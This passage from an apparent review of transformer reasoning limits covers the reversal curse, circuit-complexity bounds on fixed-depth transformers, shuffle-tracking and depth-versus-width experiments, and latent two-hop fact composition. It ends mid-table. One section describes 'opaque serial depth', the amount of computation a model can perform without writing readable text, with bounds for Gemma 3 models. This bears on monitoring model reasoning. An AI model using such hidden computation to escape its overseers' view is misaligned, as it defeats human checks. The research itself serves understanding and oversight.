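Left-to-right training effectively stores a fact in one direction if the fact appears in only one order. Models fail completely to recall invented facts in the reverse direction, and size made no difference between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. Calderon and colleagues' results for the Gemma 3 models also suggest that size improves storage more than recall. Between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% to 23%, while the share stored but not reliably recalled grew to as much as 40% without written reasoning.

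But the transformer architecture does not impose the limit. Left-to-right transformers have recalled facts in reverse after training on fill-in-the-blank examples, reversed text or identity statements, and Wang and Sun's models did so with no special examples once each entity had its own symbol. The experiments with position encoding and memory layers show that architecture does affect how readily a link learned in one direction carries over to the other. The immediate cause is the training objective combined with the data, because next-token prediction trains the model to recall A from B only if some text puts B first.

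The reversal curse therefore doesn't fit neatly under any one of the three explanations. Its cause is design, because it comes from the training method, but the most reliable remedy is coverage, meaning training data that states the fact in the missing direction. A larger model trained on more text should therefore show a smaller gap on well-known facts but still fail on obscure ones that its training data states in only one direction. A model that learned reversal as a general procedure would not need that coverage. So far the clearest example is Wang and Sun's models, which used symbols in place of names.

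## What can a fixed number of layers not compute?

Unlike the reversal curse, which comes mostly from how developers train models, a limit on depth would come from the architecture itself. If a task needs more successive steps than the layers can perform in one forward pass, extra training data can't teach the model a procedure for doing it in one pass. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they require, makes this idea precise, although its main result about transformers depends on an unproven assumption.

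### Circuits of fixed depth

Theorists compare neural networks with circuits, which are diagrams of simple gates that each turn some 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work at once, so depth measures how long a computation takes with enough parallel hardware.

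TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer. The number of gates may grow with the input length *n*, but only polynomially, for example as n² or n³. Each gate can take any number of inputs and compute AND, OR, NOT or majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Majority gates make the class fairly powerful because they let circuits count. Adding constant 0s or 1s to a majority gate's inputs turns it into a test of whether at least *k* of the real inputs are 1, and running this test for every *k* in parallel gives the exact number of 1s. With a few more levels, a circuit can add a long list of numbers, multiply or sort.

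Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC0 in a single forward pass, a result they build on in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025). Roughly, the argument is that each layer adds, multiplies and compares numbers, and takes weighted averages over all the tokens. A TC0 circuit can do each of these in a fixed number of levels, provided the numbers are short. A 32-layer network therefore becomes a circuit with 32 times as many levels as one layer needs, however long the input is.

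The precision assumption is that the numbers are short. The 2023 proof lets the number of bits in each number grow in proportion to log₂ n, where n is the number of tokens in the input. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, which is enough bits to store a token's position. With unlimited precision the proof would fail, because a single number could hold the entire input. Real models usually store each number in 16 bits or fewer, however long the text is.

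### Tracking a sequence of shuffles

Suppose someone lays out five cards in a row and rearranges them repeatedly, following a list of instructions. The obvious way to find where each card ends up is to follow the list one instruction at a time, so 1,024 rearrangements take 1,024 steps.

It is quicker to merge neighbouring shuffles. If one shuffle moves the third card to the front, it turns ABCDE into CABDE. If the next moves the fifth card to third place, it turns CABDE into CAEBD. A single shuffle that turns ABCDE directly into CAEBD can replace the pair. Merging 1,024 shuffles in pairs leaves 512, merging those leaves 256, and after ten rounds only one is left. The merges within a round don't depend on each other, so a network can do them in parallel. Doubling the number of shuffles adds just one round:

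rounds = ⌈log₂ n⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The number of rounds still grows without limit, while the number of layers in a finished network doesn't.

Some lists of shuffles have a shortcut. If every instruction moves cards from the front to the back, the order of the instructions doesn't matter, so a TC0 circuit can find the answer by adding up the number of cards moved, even for a long list. For shuffles in general, the order does matter. A more complicated fixed-depth method still works for four cards, but nobody has found one for five. Tracking five cards is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits can solve with two-input gates and a depth proportional to log n. It is just as hard with only the 60 "even" shuffles, those equivalent to an even number of swaps, which Merrill and Sabharwal use in their experiments.

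### An assumption that remains unproved

The impossibility result therefore assumes that TC0 and NC1 are different. If they were the same, some fixed-depth circuit of reasonable size could track five cards, and there would be no reason to think a fixed-depth transformer couldn't. Most theorists expect the classes to differ, but *Applicative theories can count* (2026), a logic paper, lists the question as open.

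AI systems proved several important limits on circuits in late 2026, but the best known of them don't settle what a fixed number of layers can't compute. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP shows that a certain function of a matrix, the permanent, can't be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, because circuits that can only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary ones.

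*OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model proved the first lower bound of its kind that grows faster than the length of the input. The bound is on the size, rather than the depth, of ordinary circuits that check whether all the items in a list are different. This problem can't separate TC0 from NC1, because a fixed-depth circuit can solve it by comparing every pair of items at once.

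Proofs of this type are hard because they have to rule out every possible circuit. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that proving that P and NP differ would likewise require showing that every possible set of neural-network weights fails. Even such a proof would leave the shuffle question open, because TC0 and NC1 both lie inside P.

### How much depth is enough

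Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper proves a positive result that needs no such assumption. A transformer can track *n* shuffles with

layers = 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

which is 45 layers for 1,024 shuffles and four more for each doubling. If the network has to reuse the same block of layers in every round, it needs 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9 layer applications, or 89 for 1,024 shuffles. Much of the proof is about bookkeeping. In each round the network must work out which tokens should merge, and for that it has to divide position numbers and find the remainders.

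The same formulas apply to any pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory could check by reading left to right. For the cards, the machine only has to store their current order.

Finding out whether a route connects two towns on a map also takes a logarithmic number of rounds. The network begins with the pairs of towns that have a direct road between them. If it already knows which pairs are at most four roads apart, it can find those at most eight apart by looking for a town in the middle that is within four of each. The number of layers is

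layers = 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18

so 32 layers are enough for 128 towns. But the method also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is about 2.1 million for 128 towns. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers could handle 2.1 billion towns, and call such limits practically unbounded. That many towns would need about 10²⁸ blank tokens, so the working space would run out long before the depth did.

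Some problems that an ordinary computer can solve quickly probably need more than logarithmic depth. One example is computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, where nobody knows how to merge partial results in the same way. This limit also depends on the unproved assumption that two larger classes, NC and P, are different.

### Why width is an expensive substitute

A wider network could merge more than two shuffles at a time and so finish in fewer rounds. The simplest way to merge them is to look up the result in a table with an entry for every possible combination. With 60 possible shuffles, the size of the table explodes:

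| Shuffles merged at a time | Rounds needed for 1,024 shuffles | Entries in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3,600 |
| 4 | 5 | about 13 million |
| 32 | 2 | about 10⁵⁷ |

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with input length. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the width such a transformer needs to track shuffles must grow faster than any polynomial, though cleverer methods may need less width than a lookup table.

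A short chain of thought doesn't help either, because the transformer is still limited to TC0 if the number of written steps grows only as log n. A longer chain can solve the problem by recording the order of the cards after every shuffle, but 1,024 shuffles then take 1,024 written steps, each with its own forward pass. Extra layers solve it in ten rounds within a single pass.

### Limits that need no conjecture

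Theorists can prove limits outright if they assume less precise arithmetic. When every stored number has a fixed number of bits, however long the input, a transformer can't count exactly over a long text, and fixed-depth circuits without majority gates can simulate it. Such circuits of reasonable size can't compute parity (whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even). Johan Håstad proved a strong version of this in the 1980s, showing that the number of gates must grow exponentially in a power of the string's length.

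Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, uses this result to compare a transformer with Gated DeltaNet and a hybrid of the two. Gated DeltaNet processes its input from left to right, updating a fixed-size memory as it goes. The hybrid combines attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, as the language model Qwen3-Next does. In Steifer's task, the model receives a string of bits and then a position, and must determine whether the bit at that position differs from the parity of the whole string. For the string 10110 and position 2, the parity is 1 because there are three 1s, and the second bit is 0, so the answer is yes.

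With a fixed number of layers and a width that grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the pure transformer needs a chain of thought whose length grows as some power of the input length. The pure DeltaNet is limited by its memory, because it reads the string before the question specifies a bit. At most two strings of length *n* give the same answers at every position, so the memory must have at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible states, which requires n − 1 bits. If the memory is smaller, a later chain of thought cannot recover the lost information. The hybrid answers immediately, using only one DeltaNet layer to track the parity and two attention layers to find the requested bit.

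These bounds depend heavily on the precision assumption. Steifer allows extra bits only for temporary totals inside certain operations. If precision can grow with log n, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's setting, parity is no longer outside the theoretical limit, because majority gates can count the 1s. Steifer also cites a proof that ordinary transformers of fixed depth can compute parity if the numbers that encode each token's position grow fast enough.

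### What training finds

These results are about whether suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether it does by training transformers of different sizes on 100 million sequences of even shuffles. After each shuffle, the network had to give the combined result so far. They trained each size several times and recorded the longest sequence on which any run was still at least 95% accurate.

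For networks with a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, the results closely fitted

layers = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8

Each doubling of the length therefore took about five more layers, close to the four in the theoretical construction. For networks with 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024, the fit was

n = 7.2 · log₂(width) − 41.7

so each doubling of the width added only about seven shuffles. According to these formulas, a network with 6 layers and a width of 512 can track about 23 shuffles. Quadrupling the number of layers raises this to about 313, while doubling the width raises it to about 30, even though both changes roughly quadruple the number of parameters in the layers. If the second formula held far beyond the widths tested, a 6-layer network would need a width of about 700 trillion to reach 313 shuffles.

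Training therefore found solutions whose depth grew much as the theory predicts. But the training sequences contained up to 1,024 shuffles, which covered every length in the test, so the experiment measured how much the networks could compute rather than a generalization gap.

Networks can fail on inputs longer than any in training, even when the task is within their theoretical reach. Parity is a well-known example. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which tasks cause this failure using RASP, a small programming language whose commands correspond to operations that transformer layers can perform. They conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs tends to work on longer ones if a short RASP program solves the task at every length. Parity has no obvious short program in the version of RASP they used. When they changed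 the format of parity and addition problems so that short programs would work, the networks did much better on longer inputs.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved part of this idea in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They showed that, for a broad family of tasks, an idealized learner that prefers simple solutions will handle longer inputs correctly once its training examples are long enough. Real training may differ from this ideal, but their experiments on a range of tasks largely agreed with the theory.

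Failure on longer inputs is therefore weak evidence that a network has too few layers. The network may have enough layers for the correct procedure but have learned another one that works only on the lengths in its training data. Researchers can check this by training the same network on the longer inputs. If it then succeeds on new examples of that length, it already had enough layers.

### Finite tests and real models

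The main objection to the depth explanation is that the impossibility results concern inputs that grow without limit. Every real test has a longest input, and for any fixed length some number of layers is enough. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 32 layers, as in the language model OLMo 7B, are enough to track 64 shuffles, and 80 layers, as in Llama 3.1 70B, are enough to track 262,144. (They give 107 and 440,000 because they don't round the number of rounds up to a whole number.) The formula also overestimates the number of layers needed. It gives 29 for 64 shuffles, but their trained networks needed only about 13.

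Most of the gaps in earlier sections involve far fewer steps. The sentences in COGS nest clauses at most twelve deep, and a question that combines two known facts needs only two steps. The TC0 result doesn't predict that a model with dozens of layers will fail on either.

A defender of the depth explanation can reply that a language model can't devote all its layers to one chain of steps. It may need several layers to recognize a multi-token name, and several more to recall a fact about that person, before it can start the next step. The six-layer networks also reached their limit at about 23 shuffles, which is not a long input. Depth can therefore matter at ordinary input lengths, but researchers have to establish that by experiment, for instance by adding layers while keeping the training data the same.

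It is also unclear how many steps a single layer provides. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, avoid the question by counting elementary operations instead of layers. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of operations a model can perform without producing readable text. In an ordinary transformer, that chain is limited to a single forward pass. Multiplying two numbers counts as one operation. Adding up *n* numbers counts as about log₂ n, because a circuit can add them in pairs, just as it can merge shuffles.

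They calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, using the longest input that each model accepts:

| Model | Upper bound on serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the serial depth. Serial depth grows in proportion to the number of layers, but only logarithmically with width and input length. For example, doubling the length of the text adds just 20 operations to the serial depth of the 27B model. Scaling up a model in the usual way therefore adds far more parallel than serial computation.

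These figures don't measure how many useful steps a model performs, because most of the operations are parts of ordinary sums, and a shallower circuit might compute the same function. A bound of 4,490 would rule out a task for Gemma 3 1B only if someone proved that every circuit of reasonable size needs a longer chain of operations to do it. Such proofs are extremely difficult, which is also why nobody has yet proved that TC0 and NC1 are different.

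## Does adding layers help more than adding width?

To test whether networks have too few layers for ordinary inputs, researchers can add layers and see whether the generalization gap shrinks. Adding layers usually also adds parameters, so any improvement could come from the network's larger size instead of its depth. For a fair comparison, researchers have to make the layers narrower as they add more, so that the total number of parameters stays about the same.

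### Trading width for depth

A transformer layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's list of numbers separately. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, kept the attention part the same and narrowed the feed-forward part to pay for extra layers. If each token's list has *d* numbers and the feed-forward part has width *f*, then

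parameters per layer = 2·d·f + 4·d²

where the second term is the attention part.

Suppose a network has 6 layers, with *d* = 512 and *f* = 2,048. Each layer has about 3.1 million parameters, for a total of 18.9 million. With 12 layers and the same total, each layer can have only about 1.6 million. Attention uses 1.05 million of those, which leaves enough for a feed-forward width of 512, a quarter of the original. With 18 layers, attention alone would use all 18.9 million parameters.

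The deepest networks in such a comparison are therefore at a disadvantage because their layers are very thin. Petty and colleagues found that networks got worse at predicting text once *f* fell below *d*.

### A benefit that levels off early

They built networks of many depths with 41 million, 134 million or 374 million parameters in total. They trained each on about 131 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on four tasks that test new combinations. Two of the tasks were COGS and a version of it with a simpler output format. The other two were GeoQuery, which involves turning questions about US geography into database queries, and rewriting active sentences as passive ones.

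Deeper networks generally did better, but most of the benefit came from the first few layers. Accuracy levelled off after 4 to 6 layers on COGS and after 2 to 4 on simplified COGS and GeoQuery, regardless of the model's total size. The results for passive sentences were too irregular to show a clear threshold. Both versions of COGS test the same language skills, so some of the layers that helped on the original probably handled its output format.

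For predicting ordinary text, by contrast, the best depth rose with network size, from 5 layers to 12 and then 24. The largest networks could therefore make good use of 24 layers on this task, yet gained little beyond 6 on COGS. Thin layers can't explain why the gains on COGS levelled off so early, because at that depth the layers were not yet thin enough to hurt performance.

Depth seems to improve generalization directly, not just by making networks better language models. Petty and colleagues took earlier versions of deeper networks, saved when they predicted text only as well as a shallower network did at the end of its training. After fine-tuning on COGS, the deeper networks still generalized better, up to about six layers. The same was true when they compared networks at points in fine-tuning where in-distribution loss was equal. However, each check used only one training run per condition.

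### New sentence structures

The gains on COGS came almost entirely from sentences that put familiar words in new positions. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) describes accuracy on new sentence structures as near 0%, even for the largest networks with up to 32 layers.

One of the structures makes a shortage of layers an unlikely cause. In training, a phrase such as "on the bed" describes only grammatical objects, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed", but in the test it describes a subject, as in "A hedgehog on the bed ate the cake". The second sentence should take no more steps to interpret than the first. Output format is part of the problem, but shallow transformers still scored low, though above zero, on new structures in the reformatted ReCOGS.

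*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) describes a different kind of system that did much better, one that works with the operations of a formal grammar. It scored 100% on all 18 lexical categories in COGS and on two of the three structural ones, so its design seems to have solved the nesting problem. It scored 0% on the third structural category, in which a phrase is attached to a subject. The paper attributes this to the training data, which never requires the system to attach such a phrase on that side of the verb. The scores come from a single run and a measure called type exact match, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Petty and colleagues.

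### Larger models

More recent comparisons use much larger models but measure only how well they predict text, using loss (lower is better). *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) compared deep and shallow models with roughly 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

| Approximate size | Best model | Loss | Deeper model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24 layers, width 1,792 | 2.821 | 80 layers, width 1,024 | 2.978 |
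| 3 billion | 40 layers, width 2,432 | 2.519 | 72 layers, width 1,792 | 2.681 |
| 7 billion | 32 layers, width 4,096 | 2.298 | 64 layers, width 2,816 | 2.417 |

This supports the view that depth can be excessive for a given budget, but the details are unreliable. Fahim and Karim trained each model only once, and they give two different sizes for the 64-layer model, 6.38 billion and 7.08 billion parameters. They also propose a formula for the depth beyond which extra layers do harm and conclude that GPT-3, with 96 layers, may be about four times too deep. Their own results cast doubt on the formula, because their best 3-billion-parameter model has 40 layers and the formula gives it a limit of about 19.

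Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, separated the effects of width and depth using about 200 results from an earlier family of language models. The best fit was

loss ≈ a/width^0.98 + b/depth^1.2 + c/data^0.30 + constant

The depth exponent is about 1, with an uncertainty of about 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on depth. If the width and depth exponents are both 1, width and depth should grow in proportion, so a model with eight times as many parameters would be twice as wide and twice as deep. Fahim and Karim instead recommend that width grow much faster than depth. Neither result shows whether extra layers help with new combinations.

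### Problems with more steps

Depth matters much more when a problem has a long chain of dependencies. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small transformers from scratch on artificial school maths problems. Each problem describes many quantities in a random order, some of them irrelevant, and the model writes out its solution step by step. The training problems needed at most 21 operations. The table shows how accurately networks with roughly equal parameter counts solved problems like those in training and problems that need 32 operations.

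| Layers | Width | Up to 21 operations (%) | 32 operations (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,920 | 97.0 | 27.3 | 69.7 |
| 8 | 1,344 | 100 | 82.6 | 17.4 |
| 12 | 1,088 | 100 | 88.0 | 12.0 |
| 16 | 960 | 100 | 89.5 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 832 | 100 | 90.9 | 9.1 |

A 20-layer network with half as many parameters still got 87.4% of the 32-operation problems right. Extra depth clearly shrank this generalization gap, though most of the improvement came between 4 and 8 layers. The 4-layer network also got only 71.7% right on problems with exactly 21 operations, a length it had trained on, so part of its difficulty was with long problems in general, not just unfamiliar lengths.

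Depth matters even when the model writes out its working, because before it writes the first step, it has to identify which quantities the answer depends on. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read this information from each layer. Early layers identified quantities close to the question in the chain of dependencies, and later layers identified more distant ones. If the training solutions also included this planning, the model would need fewer layers. Ye and colleagues caution that a chain doesn't require one layer per step, since one layer may perform several steps.

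Depth had an even stronger effect on shuffle tracking, although Merrill and Sabharwal did not hold the number of parameters constant. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) reports similar accuracy on graph problems for networks with 100,000 parameters, ranging from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40. The wide networks ran faster because hardware can do the work within a layer in parallel. A problem that in principle takes several steps is therefore not necessarily limited by depth.

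### More steps, or the same steps spread out?

Extra layers help with long chains of steps only if the model uses them to build on earlier results. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this by skipping one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the token the model was about to produce but had little effect on later computations for other tokens, so these layers seem mostly to refine the current prediction.

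Csordás and colleagues also looked for signs that harder problems used later layers. They found none when they increased the number of facts a question combined or the difficulty of a maths problem, although they tested only 20 examples at each level. They then trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 48-layer Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 28-layer one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model mostly spreads the same steps over more layers. However, the activations could match overall even if the deeper model occasionally used a new computation.

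Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of layers doing new work stayed about constant with size and did not rise for harder tasks or in models trained to write long chains of thought. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are unstable. By one measure, a 28-layer model switched from new work to refinement at layer 1 on school maths but at layer 20 or later on two other tasks.

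Why would a model spread out its steps? Liu and colleagues suggest that most middle layers make similar estimates with different errors, which partly cancel when the model adds them up. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, worked out this effect for a small model with *L* layers:

loss = C + V/L

*C* is the error that the layers share, and *V* measures how much their errors differ. If *C* is 0.02 and *V* is 0.08, going from 4 layers to 8 reduces the loss from 0.04 to 0.03, and 16 layers bring it to 0.025. Adding more layers can't bring it below 0.02. If every layer has learned the same wrong rule for an unfamiliar sentence, averaging more layers won't correct the error.

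Averaging in this model follows partly from the design, because every layer reads the same unchanged examples. Real language models probably combine averaging with successive steps. Liu and colleagues note that layers may form groups with different functions, with averaging inside each group and successive steps between groups.

### Evidence that depth use can adapt

A more controlled experiment did find that some models use more layers for longer problems. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories about families and tested whether they could infer how two people were related. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The stories had chains of 2 to 10 relations, and the model had to answer in a single token, so it could not write out its steps.

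Curth and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into a provisional answer. In some of the larger pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. The researchers suggest that Hu and colleagues missed such effects by defining difficulty loosely and averaging over many tokens.

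Fine-tuning all the parameters of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories made them use much more of their depth to combine relations, and answers to longer chains emerged in later layers. But these models did worse on chains of 11 to 15 relations, which were longer than any in training. Models that received only small adjustments to their attention components kept their accuracy on the longer chains, even though their answers emerged at about the same layer for every length.

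Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models had no layers left for longer chains. If so, using more depth on familiar problems can make generalization worse. But the lightly adjusted models had the same number of layers and succeeded, so the architecture had enough depth for these stories. Longer stories also contain more brothers and sisters, who often leave the final relationship unchanged, so these stories may be easier than their length suggests.

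### When depth is the bottleneck

If depth is the bottleneck, problems with more steps should need more layers, and adding layers should extend the range of problems a network can solve. Shuffle tracking fits this prediction well, and the artificial maths problems fit it fairly well. COGS does not fit it, because the benefit of adding layers levels off after a few, and networks still fail on new structures even with far more layers than the simplest of those structures should need.

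More successive computation might still help on COGS, despite the flat results. With standard training, extra layers may only add averaging, in which case a 32-layer network performs far fewer than 32 useful steps. Petty and colleagues point out that nested sentences need the same operation at every level, so a network that reuses one layer might handle them better than one that must learn the operation separately in each layer.

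## Why do models fail to combine two facts they know?

Models that can answer questions about two facts separately often fail to combine them unless they write out the steps. Combining them takes only two steps, so a model with dozens of layers should have plenty of depth for it. Suppose a model correctly completes "Barack's wife is" with "Michelle" and "Michelle was born in" with "1964". It may still fail to complete "Barack's wife was born in". Michelle is the bridge entity, the item that links the two facts but doesn't appear in the question. In a latent two-hop question, the model has to answer "1964" without writing "Michelle" first.

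According to the coverage explanation, a model should be able to combine the two facts if its training data already connects Barack with 1964, or at least uses the same facts in other combinations. If larger models learn general procedures, they should be able to use the result of one lookup in another, whichever two facts are involved. According to the design explanation, the layers run in a fixed order, so a model can use the second fact only if it can look it up in a layer after the one where it identifies Michelle.

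### Two lookups in eight layers

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, traced these lookups in an 8-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each. The training data contained every single fact, plus many two-hop facts built from 95% of them. The other 5% never appeared in combination. Each entity and relation was one token, so the network would read the example above as "Barack", "wife", "born in". It would then work as follows:

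1. By layer 5, the network has looked up Barack's wife and holds a representation of Michelle at the token "wife".
2. Meanwhile, it carries the relation "born in" forward at the last token without using it.
3. In layers 6 to 8, the last token collects Michelle from the token before it, and the network looks up her birth year and outputs 1964.

Wang and colleagues found this route by replacing the network's internal state at one point with the state from another question and checking whether the answer changed.

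If the network stores "Michelle was born in 1964" only in its early layers, it can still answer a direct question about her. The two-hop question requires another copy of the fact in layers 6 to 8, because the early layers have already run by the time the network has identified Michelle. Training rewards this second copy only when the fact is the second step of some two-hop example.

The results fit this account. After very long training, the network correctly answered almost all questions that combined facts in a new way, as long as it had seen those facts in other combinations. For facts that had never appeared in any combination, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million training steps, even though it formed the right bridge entity. Accuracy also stayed at zero with larger models and with more data of the same kind.

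In a second task, Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network to compare two entities, for example by age. Comparing them also takes two facts, but the network can look up both at once in its early layers. It learned to compare entities even when their facts had never appeared in a comparison. The difficulty therefore lies in using the result of one lookup to start another.

### Counting the copies

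Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, looked for the second copy by measuring how much a network can store. Earlier work had found that a well-trained transformer holds about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. Suppose 1,000 people each have 17 relations, such as a boss or a best friend, to others in the group. Picking out one person takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), so all the relations together take about 170,000 bits. A network could answer two-hop questions about them in three ways:

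| Method | Storage for the relations (bits) | New combinations of facts used in other combinations | Facts seen only singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorize the answer to every question | 2.9 million | fails | fails |
| Store each fact twice | 340,000 | works | fails |
| Store each fact once and reuse it | 170,000 | works | works |

Johnston and colleagues trained networks with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, and the amount of information the networks stored best matched the two-copy method. The networks also succeeded and failed on the types of question this method predicts. When the networks wrote out the bridge entity first, the measurements suggested a single copy, as we would expect if the next forward pass can reuse the early layers.

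This evidence is indirect. On single facts, the networks held about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of 2, which makes the comparison less precise. Johnston and colleagues also trained classifiers to read the bridge entity from the networks' activations, without success.

### What the later layers learn

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the two positions separately in a network like Wang and colleagues'. Accuracy eventually rose when the fact that had never appeared in combination came first, but it stayed near chance when that fact came second, however long they trained the network.

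Zhang and colleagues then examined what the later layers do with a single fact. When the network reads "Michelle was born in", it finds 1964 by layer 5, so the later layers only have to turn that representation into an output. A linear formula could predict the network's final state from its state at layer 5 almost perfectly. The same kind of formula worked much less well for two-hop questions, because the network still had to look up the second fact after layer 5. Training on single facts therefore doesn't train the later layers to find 1964 from Michelle.

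Zhang and colleagues supplied that practice by training only the later layers on the neglected facts, with "Michelle" and "born in" entered as internal states instead of tokens. Accuracy on two-hop questions improved substantially, even though the extra training included none. (Sharing parameters between the early and late layers also worked.) This is the best evidence that these networks fail because their later layers can't look the fact up.

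### Invented facts and natural facts

Large language models have the same trouble with newly learned facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about invented couples and birthplaces. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the 693 couples, the training data also included two-hop questions with answers, so that the models could learn to combine the facts.

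On the remaining 243 couples, the models could recall the individual facts and could mostly combine them when they reasoned in writing. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models whose probabilities Balesni and colleagues could check, the correct city was about as likely as a random one.

Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the order of the layers caused the failure. If order were the only problem, and each fact were stored in a random layer, about half the pairs should be in the right order by chance. They forced the right order by training earlier layers of Llama 3 8B on the marriages and later layers on the birthplaces. The model still failed, which counts against a simple version of the depth explanation, although this training also made the model worse at recalling single facts. They suspect that the model represents Hay differently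 as the answer to one question and as the subject of another. The later layers might then store Hay's birthplace but fail to retrieve it when Hay is represented as an answer. Wang and Sun gave a similar explanation of the reversal curse.

The models did better when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also had some success when only one fact was invented. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. No text could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator, Martin Odersky. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions, so it combined the facts in roughly 30% of the cases where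 it knew both.

Balesni and colleagues leave open why one natural fact makes such a difference. The natural fact always came second in these questions, and the two-copy account suggests that the model may have acquired a usable second copy of it during pretraining. If so, accuracy should fall back to chance when the natural fact comes first and the invented one second.

### Changing only the data

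Training on statements that add no information can help models combine facts, as it did with the reversal curse. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, added training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, such as "Michelle" to "Michelle". Ordinary transformers could then combine facts that had never appeared together in training. Accuracy was close to 100% when the first step had only one type, such as "wife", but fell steadily as the number of types rose to nine. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, two-hop reasoning is impossible without such examples.

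The architecture therefore doesn't rule out combining facts, but the networks had not learned a general procedure for it. Lin and colleagues found that a simplified network, which behaved much like the full transformers, had formed a direct link from the subject to the answer (here, from Barack to 1964). When they kept the identity examples for only some bridge entities, accuracy closely matched the share of entities they kept. They suggest that pretraining gives language models something similar to identity examples, because the models learn to copy and restate text. This could be another reason natural facts are easier to combine.

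Training on statements that combine two facts helps models only with the people those statements mention. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled about 97% of single facts but answered only about 1% of two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, such as when someone's closest friend was born. They then added two-hop statements about some of the people to the pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about those people rose to as much as 76%, though the models had already seen such statements about them. Accuracy for everyone else never exceeded 2%.

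On their own, the added statements helped only when they left the friend unnamed. A model gets no practice at finding the bridge entity if the text supplies it. Without the added statements, two-hop accuracy was about 1% at every size from 124 million to 774 million parameters.

### Longer chains

A network can learn chains of three or four facts if its training data contains enough examples. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model on facts about 500 invented people connected by 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor". The table shows the smallest training set they tried that gave at least 80% accuracy on new questions.

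| Facts in the chain | Possible questions | Questions in training | Share of possible questions |
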